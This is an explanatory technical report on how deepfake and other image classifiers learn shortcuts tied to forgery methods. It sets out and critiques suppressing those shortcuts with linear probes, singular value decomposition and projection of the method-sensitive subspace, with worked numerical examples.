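# Finding and suppressing method-specific shortcuts in image classifiers with linear probes and singular value decomposition

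## Image classifiers, shortcuts and method labels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "real" and "fake". Developers usually build one by showing a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. If an accidental feature of the training pictures predicts the label as well as the cue the developers intended, the network may learn that feature instead. It may then do very well on pictures from the same source and badly on others.

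When a classifier's shortcut comes from the methods used to produce the images, one proposed remedy is to find the part of the network's internal representation that identifies the method and weaken it. The main case is deepfake detection, the task of telling manipulated or synthetic faces from genuine ones. Detectors tend to learn the traces left by the particular forgery programs used in their training data.

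### From picture to score

Most image classifiers work in two stages. First, a feature extractor with many layers condenses the picture into a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $z$. Then a final linear layer, the head, turns that vector into a decision. The preprint *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its detectors this way and presents Shortcut-Subspace Suppression (S³), the fullest version of this report's approach to suppressing shortcuts. The value of $d$ is 2,048 for Xception, a network common in deepfake research, and 768 for CLIP, a network that learned from captioned images.

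The head holds one list of $d$ weights per class. With only two classes the difference between the two lists is all that matters, so write $h$ for the "fake" weights minus the "real" weights. The head multiplies $h$ and $z$ entry by entry and adds up the products:

$$\text{score} = h \cdot z + b = h_1 z_1 + h_2 z_2 + \dots + h_d z_d + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant. Take $d = 3$, $z = (2, 0.5, -1)$, $h = (1, -2, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$. The score is $2 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, a mild lean towards "fake", which a standard squashing function converts to a probability of about 0.62. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, describe the head's weights as class prototypes: each class has its own arrow in the space of feature vectors, and a picture scores high for a class when its vector points the same way.

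The head's only input is $z$, and it takes a weighted sum of the $d$ numbers in $z$. Any cue that affects the decision must therefore be encoded in those numbers. Usually the cue is spread over many of them, and no single entry stands for a recognizable feature of the image.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners, and the network learned position and ignored shape. The usual test did not reveal this because its pictures came from the same source and had the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy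 fell to chance.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails on new data. A cue that still predicts the label on new data is transferable. Whether a given cue is a shortcut or transferable therefore depends on which new data the classifier is applied to.

Backgrounds are a common source of shortcuts. Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so grass predicts "cow". In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed that a commercial recognition service labelled cows on an alpine pasture correctly but missed a cow on a beach. They measured the effect with wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and so keep the same background. A classifier trained on ten locations got 19% of new pictures from those locations wrong, and 41% of pictures from other locations. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. A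 gap remained after cropping, so scenery cannot be the whole explanation, though a crop still contains some background and the local lighting.

More recent networks also rely on the background. Bersch and colleagues erased the object from photographs, filled the hole with plausible background, and tested whether six networks could still classify the missing object. The networks were correct 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The background's effect varies a great deal by class. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted objects onto various backgrounds and averaged the results over 20 classifiers. Accuracy on airplanes was 51 percentage points lower against buildings than against plain grey, while no background reduced accuracy on dogs by more than about two points.

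Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical example that is closer to deepfake detection. A network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly poorly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was at each hospital. A deepfake detector can learn to recognise forgery programs in the same way. The problem is more severe for deepfakes because a forgery program produces only fakes, while a hospital has both sick and healthy patients. A detector that recognises every program in its training set has therefore solved the training task completely without learning anything about forgery in general.

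### Forgery traces

There are many such programs, which *DF40* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sorts into face swapping, face reenactment (which makes a face copy someone else's expressions or movements), entire face synthesis and face editing (which changes an attribute such as age). According to the paper, many older face-swapping programs generate a new face and blend it into the original frame through a mask, and detectors that search for blending artefacts do very well on the older datasets. Newer programs such as SimSwap and FaceDancer generate the whole frame, including the background, so they leave no such artefacts. Blending artefacts are therefore a sound cue for programs that blend, but a detector that uses them to identify face swapping in general is relying on a shortcut.

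The standard measure of how well a detector generalizes is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real images score 0.6 and 0.1. The fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC doesn't require a cut-off between "real" and "fake", and it doesn't depend on how many fakes there are.

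An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector ranks genuine images as more fake than forgeries more often than not. Wang and colleagues trained Xception on reenactment and got an AUC of 0.9979 on reenactment but 0.3774 on face editing, where the detector ranked the images wrongly in about 62% of pairs. The editing test used only one program, e4e, so the figure describes that program and not editing in general. Reversing the scores would raise the AUC to about 0.62, so they still carry some information about real and fake. This doesn't help in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which future programs will need the reversal.

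Such failures occur in more than one network. In *DeepfakeGenome*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 15 detectors on FaceForensics++, a widely used dataset with four forgery programs, and tested them on 59 other programs. They report average AUCs between 0.46 and 0.73, though the 0.46 is doubtful because the same detector's listed scores by forgery type would average about 0.69. Effort, a detector that adapts CLIP, is a clearer example. It reached 0.96 on 16 programs that use generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, but 0.44 on 11 closed-source programs. *DeepfakeGenome* attributes the failures to the narrow training set. That fits the shortcut explanation, but a low AUC alone does not show which cue failed.

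### Method labels

Finding the part of $z$ that identifies the program requires a method label, which records which program made each picture. Forgery datasets often include these labels because the people who make the forgeries keep track of the programs they use. Yan and colleagues, for example, ran 40 named programs, mostly on real footage from existing collections. *Towards Interactive Deepfake Analysis* (2025) describes the result as 40 subsets of fakes, each corresponding to one technique.

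Fakes collected outside purpose-built datasets seldom have a method label. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) could establish the method for only 241 of its 1,062 YouTube deepfakes. Even a purpose-built dataset can lack the label. The makers of the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset used eight techniques, but according to the survey *Deepfake Detection* (2022), they labelled each video only "real" or "fake" in the published data.

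Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that many methods for correcting shortcuts need labels for the misleading cue, and that such labels are rarely available. One of their examples is a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. The label in that case would state whether each picture contains the tag. Deepfake detection has an advantage because method labels are available, but they are less specific. They name the program and not the trace it left, so the procedure must find the trace.

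The feature vectors do seem to contain information about the method used to make a fake. Wang and colleagues trained Xception on real and fake faces without method labels, then plotted its feature vectors in two dimensions. The fakes fell into separate clusters, one per method. This is good evidence that the network encodes the method, but weaker evidence that the head uses it.

### Directions, projections and ranked directions

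If we treat the $d$ numbers of a feature vector as coordinates, each picture is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. Imagining three dimensions is enough to understand what follows.

A direction is an arrow $u$ of length 1 from the origin. The dot product $u \cdot z$ measures how far the point $z$ lies along it. If a direction tracked blending artefacts, the dot product would be high for pictures with them and low for pictures without them. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by scaling and adding a few directions. Two directions that do not lie on one line span a plane.

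Orthogonal projection splits a vector into a part that lies in a subspace and a part at right angles to it. Projecting a point onto the floor, for example, moves it straight down to the floor. In two dimensions, let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $z = (5, 5)$. The reading $u^\top z$ is $3 + 4 = 7$, so the part of $z$ along $u$ is $7u = (4.2, 5.6)$, and the rest is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Subtracting all of the part along $u$ reduces the reading to zero. Subtracting half of it leaves $(2.9, 2.2)$, with a reading of 3.5. The fraction subtracted is the suppression strength $\alpha$. If the columns of a matrix $U_r$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, the part of $z$ in the subspace they span is $U_r U_r^\top z$.

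Singular value decomposition (SVD) factors a matrix $W$ into $U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$, called the left singular vectors, are directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much of the total squared length of $W$'s columns they capture. The first captures as much as possible, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The squares of the singular values in $\Sigma$ are the amounts captured by each direction. For example, if the columns of $W$ are $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(-3, 1, 0)$, their total squared length is 20, of which 18 (90%) lies along the first axis and 2 along the second. When the columns lie close to a plane or another low-dimensional subspace, a few directions describe them almost completely.

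The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The cross-covariance is the matrix of covariances between the features and the method labels. Each label is written in one-hot form, as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for the picture's method.

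### The procedure and its origins

In outline, the procedure has four steps.

1. **Probe.** Freeze the network, collect feature vectors of fakes with known methods, and fit a linear probe, that is, a linear classifier that predicts the method label from $z$. Its weights form a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and one column for each of the $K$ methods.
2. **SVD.** Decompose $W$ to get a ranked list of the directions that the probe uses to tell methods apart.
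3. **Choice of rank.** Keep the first $r$ directions. Their span is the method-sensitive subspace $S$.
4. **Suppression.** Remove a fraction $\alpha$ of whatever lies in $S$. One can do this to the feature vectors themselves, to the training signal while the network is still learning, or to selected neurons in a finished network. S³ has a version of the second, Null Space Projection (NSP), and of the third, Neuron Activation Editing (NAE).

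The method assumes, as Wang and colleagues state, that the features distinguishing one forgery program from another are specific to those programs and unlikely to carry over to new ones. This is plausible, but the first three steps do not test it. The probe is trained only to tell fakes from other fakes, so its training does not prevent it from using a direction that the head also needs to tell fakes from real images.

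Early work on removing a concept from a representation by linear projection dealt mostly with text. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues took differences between word vectors such as "he" and "she", computed their main directions, and zeroed the components of gender-neutral words along them. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes later findings that much of the gender information remained. It
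introduces iterative nullspace projection, which learns the directions from a series of classifiers. A later method, LEACE, uses a single formula instead. Projection was also applied to image classifiers before S³. Delzer and Bender describe P-ClArC, a 2022 technique that projects out the direction of a known confounder such as a watermark. S³ followed in June 2026 and applies projection to forgery methods, taking the directions from the SVD of a probe.

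## Training a linear probe on the method label

Each training example for the linear probe pairs a feature vector $z$ with a method label $m$. The detector stays frozen, so training changes only the probe weights $W$.

### Fitting the weights

Each column $w_k$ of $W$ belongs to one program. For a given $z$ the probe computes $K$ scores, $w_1 \cdot z$ to $w_K \cdot z$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

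$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot z}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot z}}.$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log p_m$, which is large when the probe gives the true program a low probability. At each step, every column changes by a small multiple $\eta$ of an average over the training images:

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta \cdot \text{average of } (y_k - p_k)\, z,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if program $k$ made the image and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are three programs and all weights start at zero, so every probability is 1/3. A fake from program 1 then pulls $w_1$ towards its feature vector with a factor of 2/3 and pushes $w_2$ and $w_3$ away with a factor of 1/3 each. As the probabilities improve these changes shrink, and the images that the probe still confuses dominate the average.

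Adding the same vector to every column leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The labels therefore determine only the differences between columns.

Wang and colleagues use this kind of probe in S³, with no constant term. They chose a linear probe because its weights show which directions predict the method. A non-linear probe might predict better, but it would have no single matrix to decompose. Training the probe took only 16 seconds for an already trained Xception detector.

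### Choices that affect the weights

The natural place to probe is the final feature vector, because a trace that doesn't reach it cannot affect the detector's score. Forgery traces may be easier to read in earlier layers, though, since they are often fine pixel patterns. Some other image properties are easier to read before the last layer. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, trained linear probes at different depths of a 24-layer version of the image network DINOv2. Probes for surface orientation did best at layer 18, probes for distance at layer 21, and probes for object categories at layer 24.

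The loss is an average over images, so a program with ten times as many fakes as another has ten times the influence on $W$. The number of fakes per program varies in DF40, so Wang and colleagues balanced the training data by drawing 1,000 pairs of real and fake images per program, with at most ten frames from any video.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, matters most when the programs are easy to tell apart. If some $W$ already classifies every training image correctly, doubling it raises the probability of each correct label and lowers the loss. Without a penalty, the weights keep growing and the result depends on when training stops. Wang and colleagues report neither the penalty they used, if any, nor the probe's accuracy. A quick check is to train the probe from several random starting points and compare the results. When Zhou and colleagues did this three times with DINOv2,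 the leading directions of the probe's weights were very similar (above 0.93, where 1 means identical) for subspaces of up to 16 directions, but the similarity was low from about 64 directions on. Those probes could have hundreds of outputs, while an S³ probe has about a dozen at most, so these cut-offs do not apply to S³.

Developers must also decide whether to give real images their own column. If they do, the probe needs directions that separate real images from fakes, which is the detector's own task, and the SVD may then place those directions in the subspace to be suppressed. Leaving real images out avoids this. Wang and colleagues define $K$ as the number of forgery methods, which suggests that they trained their probe on fakes only. The 18,500 added parameters they report for Xception are also consistent with this. One of their training sets contains nine face-swapping programs, and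 nine columns of 2,048 weights make 18,432 parameters, while a tenth column for real images would bring the total to 20,480. However, the match is close but not exact, and they do not specify which training set the count refers to.

### What a weight vector measures

It would be natural to read $w_1 - w_2$ as an arrow from the average fake of program 2 to the average fake of program 1. In general it points elsewhere. Suppose the feature vectors of the two programs follow normal distributions with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best evidence for program 1 over program 2 is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

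$$\log \frac{p(z \mid 1)}{p(z \mid 2)} = \tfrac12 (z-\mu_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_2) - \tfrac12 (z-\mu_1)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_1).$$

The terms that are quadratic in $z$ cancel, which leaves $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ plus a constant. The best weight vector is therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2).$$

With more programs, the same formula holds for the difference between any two columns. Real feature vectors won't follow normal distributions exactly, so the formula only approximately describes a trained probe.

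The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ can give a feature a large weight merely because it helps cancel noise in another feature. The brain-imaging paper *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an example. One measurement equals the signal minus some noise, and a second equals the noise alone. Their sum is the signal, so the best predictor gives each a weight of 1, even though the second is unrelated to the signal.

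A milder version could easily occur in a deepfake detector. Suppose $z$ has two entries that both vary with the lighting, each with variance 1 and with a covariance of 0.8. On average, the programs differ by 1 on the first entry and not at all on the second. The formula gives $w \propto (1, -0.8)$, so the probe uses the second entry to subtract the effect of lighting from the first. If we treated $w$ as the program's trace and suppressed it, we would also remove lighting information. We would also miss part of the trace, since removing everything along $w$ leaves 62% of the distance between the two means.

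Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned brain researchers about this problem in 2014, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The size of the effect varies in practice. In *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification*, classifiers gave slightly but reliably higher weights to parts of the scan with more correlated noise (average rank correlation 0.045, p = 0.001). Brain scans are a poor basis for guessing how large the effect is in deepfake features.

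A standard correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the data, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does for brain recordings. In the lighting example, this turns $(1, -0.8)$ into $(0.36, 0)$, which correctly points along the first entry alone. A strong penalty on the weights has a similar effect, because it draws the columns towards the differences between the means. S³ takes the SVD of $W$ without the correction, so its subspace can include noise-cancelling directions.

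### The premise that method cues are shortcuts

Even a perfect estimate of the directions that distinguish programs is useful only if those directions are shortcuts, as Wang and colleagues assume. There is a good case for this assumption. A transferable cue has to appear in fakes from many programs. If it is about equally strong in all of them, it doesn't help to tell them apart, so giving it weight would not improve the probe except by cancelling noise. That leaves the traces that differ between programs, and there is little reason to expect those in the output of a new program. Suppression can help even if some of the directions aren't shortcuts, as long as most of what it removes is specific to the training programs.

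Wang and colleagues tested the premise on a detector trained on reenactment. They classified images as real or fake using only the part of each feature vector inside the method-sensitive subspace. The AUC stayed close to its original level on reenactment but fell sharply on face swapping, entire face synthesis and editing. This supports the premise that the subspace contains cues that work on the training programs and fail on others. However, they compared the subspace with the full feature vector, not with a random subspace of the same size. Keeping only a few of the 2,048 dimensions might harm transfer regardless of which ones are kept. Zhou and colleagues ran a random-subspace control for their own probes, and the same control would make this result easier to interpret.

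The argument's weak point is its requirement that a transferable cue be equally strong in fakes from every program. The table gives the average strength of three imaginary cues in real images and in fakes from two training programs, A and B.

| Cue | Real images | Fakes from A | Fakes from B | Difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A leaves it | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both leave it, A more strongly | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
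| Both leave it equally | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three cues are stronger on average in fakes than in real images, so the detector's head can use any of them. If the noise is uncorrelated and equal across cues, the probe gives the same weight to the cue that only program A leaves as to the cue that both programs leave at different strengths, although the second is more likely to appear in fakes from a third program. The probe gives no weight to the cue that both programs leave equally, even if the next generation of programs will not leave it.

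### A cue that every training program shares

Blending is probably a cue of the kind that every training program leaves. If $I_F$ is the new face, $I_B$ the original frame and $M$ the mask, the blended image is

$$I = M \odot I_F + (1 - M) \odot I_B,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. This step is called alpha blending. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, propose that the leading detectors of single frames work mainly by finding the mismatches this step leaves behind, and not the traces of particular generators. The standard training set, FaceForensics++, consists of faces blended into existing frames.

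Yermakov and colleagues mainly use self-blended images, which are real photographs blended with slightly altered copies of themselves. These images have the marks of blending, but no generator was used to make them. They replaced the fakes in nine test sets with self-blended images, then tested detectors trained only on FaceForensics++, which had never seen such images. Two of the detectors, ForAda and GenD, reached average AUCs of 0.974 and 0.976. Blending marks alone are evidently enough for these detectors to classify an image as fake.

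To find out how much a detector depends on those marks, the researchers added 720 self-blended images to a training set of 720 real and 2,880 fake samples. When they labelled the additions "fake", the average AUC over 15 datasets rose from 0.893 to 0.911. When they labelled them "real", so that blending no longer indicated a fake, the average fell to 0.828. A detector that relied on other cues should have lost little. On FaceForensics++, the AUC fell only from 0.966 to 0.947, so the network could still use other cues to recognise fakes made by the programs in its training data, but those cues transferred less well. An average of 0.828 is still far above chance, so the experiment doesn't show that blending is the only transferable cue. The average also fell less with two other blending techniques, to 0.882 with Poisson and 0.873 with Laplacian.

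In a further test without fakes, Yermakov and colleagues took 178 real videos, brightened the face and pasted it back. With a sharp edge around the face, GenD distinguished these videos from unedited ones with an AUC above 0.96 when the face was only 10% brighter. With a blurred edge, it needed the face to be about 60% brighter to do as well. Effort and ForAda reached an AUC of about 0.98 with a sharp edge and a face 20% brighter. The detector FS-VFM, which was first trained on unlabelled faces, was much less sensitive and levelled off near 0.75, so the hypothesis doesn't fit every detector equally well.

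If all the training programs blend in the same way, blending won't help a method probe tell them apart, and suppressing the probe's directions will leave the detector's reliance on blending intact. The detector will then do badly on programs that don't blend. On RedFace, a 2025 dataset with both face swaps and entirely synthetic faces, GenD's AUC was 0.996 on the swaps and 0.239 on the synthetic faces. The corresponding AUCs were 0.908 and 0.297 for Effort, and 0.884 and 0.304 for ForAda. Yermakov and colleagues did not train a method probe, so we can only infer that one would miss blending. Programs may also blend in slightly different ways, and a probe could pick up those differences while missing what the blends have in common.

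### A transferable cue that varies between programs

The probe does flag blending when only some of the programs in the training set use it. The DeepSpeak v2 dataset includes Diff2Lip, which pastes the generated face back into the frame, and LivePortrait, which does not. Six detectors had an average AUC of 0.898 on Diff2Lip and 0.609 on LivePortrait. The gap was smaller among the other four programs, with AUCs of 0.807 and 0.781 for the two that blend and 0.697 and 0.684 for the two that don't. A probe trained to tell Diff2Lip from LivePortrait would probably give blending marks a large weight.

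Yet a detector that learns these marks also works well on fakes from other programs that blend. Yermakov and colleagues trained one network on DeepSpeak v2 and another on the same real videos with self-blended images in place of the fakes. Average AUC on other datasets was 0.676 for the first and 0.900 for the second. The same substitution in FFIW, another face-swap dataset, raised the average from 0.815 to 0.917. In FaceForensics++ it made little difference (0.888 before, 0.876 after), presumably because a network already learns to detect blending from the original fakes there. Suppressing the blending direction in a detector trained on DeepSpeak v2 could therefore remove one of its best cues.

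S³ may have this problem too. Its face-swapping set contains nine programs of several types, and the probe may flag blending if some of them leave stronger blending marks than others. Partial suppression, with $\alpha$ below 1, would reduce the harm. A better safeguard, which S³ does not use when building its subspace, would be to compare real and fake images along each suspect direction. If the fakes from every training program lie on the same side of the real images, as with the uneven cue in the table, the direction may be worth keeping.

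### What the features contain and what the head uses

A direction can also predict the method perfectly without affecting the detector's decisions. Adding a vector $u$ to $z$ changes the score by $h \cdot u$, where $h$ is the head's weight vector. If $h = (1, -2, 0.5)$ and $u = (2, 1, 0)$, the change is $2 - 2 + 0 = 0$. If the features encoded the method only along that direction, a probe could still predict the method from it, but suppressing the direction would not change the score. Probe accuracy is evidence about what the features contain, so testing what the head uses requires changing the features and observing the decisions.

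High accuracy can mislead developers about what the features contain, because a probe can memorise its training labels. A linear probe can fit any labels on up to $d$ linearly independent feature vectors. With $d = 2{,}048$ and 1,000 fakes from each of two programs, it could score 100% on its training images even if the labels were random. Developers should measure accuracy on new images, preferably from new videos, since frames from one video look alike.

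Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more direct check for language models. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from the vectors of the model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. This favours linear probes such as the one in S³, though a control accuracy of 71.2% still indicates a great deal of memorising. Limiting the weight matrix to rank 10 reduced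 the linear probe's control accuracy to 64.0% and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task.

For deepfakes, an equivalent control would assign each source video a random method label and train the probe to predict it from the fakes made from that video. Good performance would indicate that the probe can recognise individual source videos, so high accuracy on the true method labels would be weaker evidence that the features encode the method.

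Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too artificial, because a simple look-up table solves it with no training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes used a randomly initialised language model, so the control score depends on the features as well as the probe. A detector whose features identify faces very well could therefore have low selectivity even if it also encoded the method clearly. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the features encode the property and low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right.

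Wang and colleagues do not report their probe's accuracy, so readers cannot compute its selectivity. The best evidence that their features encode the method is still the clusters that formed in a detector trained without method labels.

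## Extracting a subspace from the probe's weights

The columns of a trained probe's weight matrix usually overlap, because programs with similar traces get similar weights. SVD replaces them with a ranked list of orthogonal directions, so a developer can suppress the first few and leave the rest of the feature space unchanged.

### What the singular vectors and values mean

SVD writes the probe's weights as a sum of simple terms:

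$$W = U\Sigma V^\top = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each term pairs a left singular vector $u_i$, a direction in feature space, with a right singular vector $v_i$, which has $K$ entries, one per program. The role of each part is easiest to see in the scores that the probe computes for an image:

$$W^\top z = \sigma_1 (u_1 \cdot z)\, v_1 + \sigma_2 (u_2 \cdot z)\, v_2 + \dots$$

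The singular value $\sigma_1$ sets how strongly $u_1 \cdot z$, the component of the image's representation $z$ along the first direction, affects the scores, and $v_1$ determines which programs' scores rise and which fall. A direction's energy is its squared singular value, often expressed as a percentage of the total.

The method-sensitive subspace $S$ is the span of the first $r$ left singular vectors of $W$. No other $r$-dimensional subspace captures more of the energy of $W$.

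Because $W$ has $K$ columns, it has at most $K$ nonzero singular values. Moving an image's features at right angles to the directions with nonzero singular values doesn't change the probe's scores. The training sets in S³ contain nine face-swapping programs, twelve reenactment programs and ten programs for entire face synthesis, so the probe can use at most twelve of Xception's 2,048 dimensions. Wang and colleagues conclude from their results that shortcuts occupy a low-dimensional subspace. This is partly true by construction, because a linear probe with twelve outputs cannot find a thirteenth direction even if the detector uses one.

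### An example with three programs

Suppose there are three features and three programs. Axis 1 carries a transferable cue that all three programs leave equally, and axes 2 and 3 carry traces that differ between programs. The probe has learned the columns $(0, 2, 0)$, $(0, -1, 1)$ and $(0, -1, -1)$:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of this matrix are orthogonal, so its singular values are the lengths of the rows, $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ for axis 2 and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for axis 3. Their squares are 6 and 2, so axis 2 has 75% of the energy, axis 3 has 25%, and axis 1 has none.

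The right singular vectors are proportional to the rows. The row for axis 2 is $(2, -1, -1)$, which separates program 1 from the other two, and the row for axis 3 is $(0, 1, -1)$, which separates program 2 from program 3. A singular vector therefore describes a contrast between groups of programs and doesn't generally belong to one program.

With $r = 1$, the subspace is axis 2. Removing it would leave axis 3, so a probe could still distinguish program 2 from program 3. With $r = 2$, the subspace contains both traces, and removing it would leave only the transferable cue, as intended.

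### Centring the columns

Adding 2 to the first entry of every column gives $(2, 2, 0)$, $(2, -1, 1)$ and $(2, -1, -1)$. Adding the same vector to every column never changes the softmax probabilities, but here it changes the SVD. The first row is now $(2, 2, 2)$, with a length of $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.46$, so axis 1 ranks first with 60% of the energy, ahead of axis 2 with 30% and axis 3 with 10%. A developer who chose $r = 1$ would remove the transferable cue and keep both traces.

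The cause is the mean column $\bar w$. If $W_c$ is the matrix that remains after subtracting $\bar w$ from every column, then

$$W W^\top = W_c W_c^\top + K\, \bar w \bar w^\top.$$

The left singular vectors of $W$ are the eigenvectors of $WW^\top$, so the second term adds an energy of $K\lvert\bar w\rvert^2$ along the mean, which is $3 \times 4 = 12$ in the example. If the mean isn't orthogonal to the contrasts between programs, it also tilts the other directions. Subtracting $\bar w$ from each column before the SVD removes this term. The centred columns sum to zero, so they span at most $K - 1$ directions.

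How much this matters depends on how the developer trained the probe. In the update rule for plain gradient descent, the labels $y_k$ and the probabilities $p_k$ each sum to 1 over all the programs, so the changes to the columns cancel and the mean column keeps its initial value. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this as one case of a general rule that idealised gradient descent conserves a corresponding quantity whenever some shift or rescaling of a network's weights leaves the loss unchanged.

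A probe that starts from zero therefore has a mean of zero and needs no centring. If it starts from random weights, the mean remains random. PyTorch, the software used for S³, by default draws each weight of a linear layer uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{d}$. The mean then has an expected energy of 1/3, or a singular value of about 0.58, which would rank last in the example above. A random direction among 2,048 dimensions is unlikely to match a transferable cue, so at worst it would waste one of the $r$ places.

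Weight decay multiplies all weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so it shrinks the mean, but often slowly. With the learning rate (0.1) and weight decay (0.0001) that Kunin and colleagues used for one of their image networks, about 90% of the mean would remain after 10,000 steps of plain gradient descent.

The optimiser Adam can make the mean grow. It divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's own recent size, so changes that would have cancelled may no longer do so. For example, if plain gradient descent would change a feature's three weights in the ratio 2 to −1 to −1, Adam's first step moves all three by the same amount $\eta$, one up and two down, and their mean falls by $\eta/3$. Wang and colleagues report using Adam and do not mention centring. It is unknown whether the mean ever became large enough to enter their subspace, but centring takes one line of code and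 cannot alter the probe's predictions.

### The scale of the features

The ranking also depends on the units of the features. If we halve the third feature of every image in the original example and double the probe's weights for it, the predictions stay the same, but the third row becomes $(0, 2, -2)$, with a length of 2.83. Axis 3 now ranks above axis 2, with 57% of the energy, so a developer who chose $r = 1$ would suppress a different trace even though the images and the programs have not changed.

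Stretching the feature space unevenly can change how the SVD ranks directions, because features that vary little tend to need large weights. The SVD can therefore rank a faint trace above a strong one. Rotating the space doesn't affect the ranking, because the singular vectors rotate with it and the singular values stay the same.

One remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation before training the probe. Each weight then measures the effect of a typical change in its feature. The developer must also suppress the subspace in the rescaled space and convert the result back, because directions at right angles in one space are generally not at right angles in the other.

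### Skipping the probe

A developer can avoid several of these problems by decomposing the cross-covariance between the features and the method labels. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, introduced this technique as spectral attribute removal (SAL), to remove information about gender or race from representations of text. If a share $\pi_k$ of the fakes comes from program $k$, the column for that program is

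$$\operatorname{Cov}(z, y_k) = \pi_k (\mu_k - \mu),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of the program's fakes and $\mu$ is the average over all fakes. These columns add up to zero, so they are already centred. There is no training and hence no initial value, optimiser or penalty that could influence the result. Removing every direction with a non-zero singular value also comes with a guarantee against linear classifiers, which the next section explains.

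The columns of the cross-covariance matrix contain differences between means, whereas the probe's weights are roughly those differences multiplied by the inverse covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. In the earlier lighting example, the probe's weights point along $(1, -0.8)$, while the cross-covariance points along the first feature alone. The two methods find the same directions when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

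Scale still affects the ranking, but in the opposite direction, because halving a feature halves its entries in the cross-covariance but doubles the probe's weights on it. Canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical technique, removes this dependence by using correlations. Shao and colleagues prefer covariances because they want the remaining features to keep their original scale.

The centring problem seems to have occurred in their test on word vectors. A linear classifier could perfectly separate 7,500 words associated with men from 7,500 associated with women. Removing the first singular direction didn't affect its accuracy, but removing the second as well reduced it to 50.2%, almost chance. With a two-valued label, a centred cross-covariance has only one direction, so removing one should have been enough. The data were probably not centred. The first direction would then be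 close to the average of all the word vectors, which contains no information about gender, and only the second would hold the difference between the groups.

### How many directions to keep

Wang and colleagues plot the energy of the singular values, without defining energy, and observe that the first few directions hold most of it. If the probe found all nine programs equally distinct, centring would leave eight directions with 12.5% of the energy each, and the first three would hold only 37.5%. A steeper curve suggests that some contrasts between programs are much stronger than others. It could also come from a large mean column, which had 60% of the energy in the example above.

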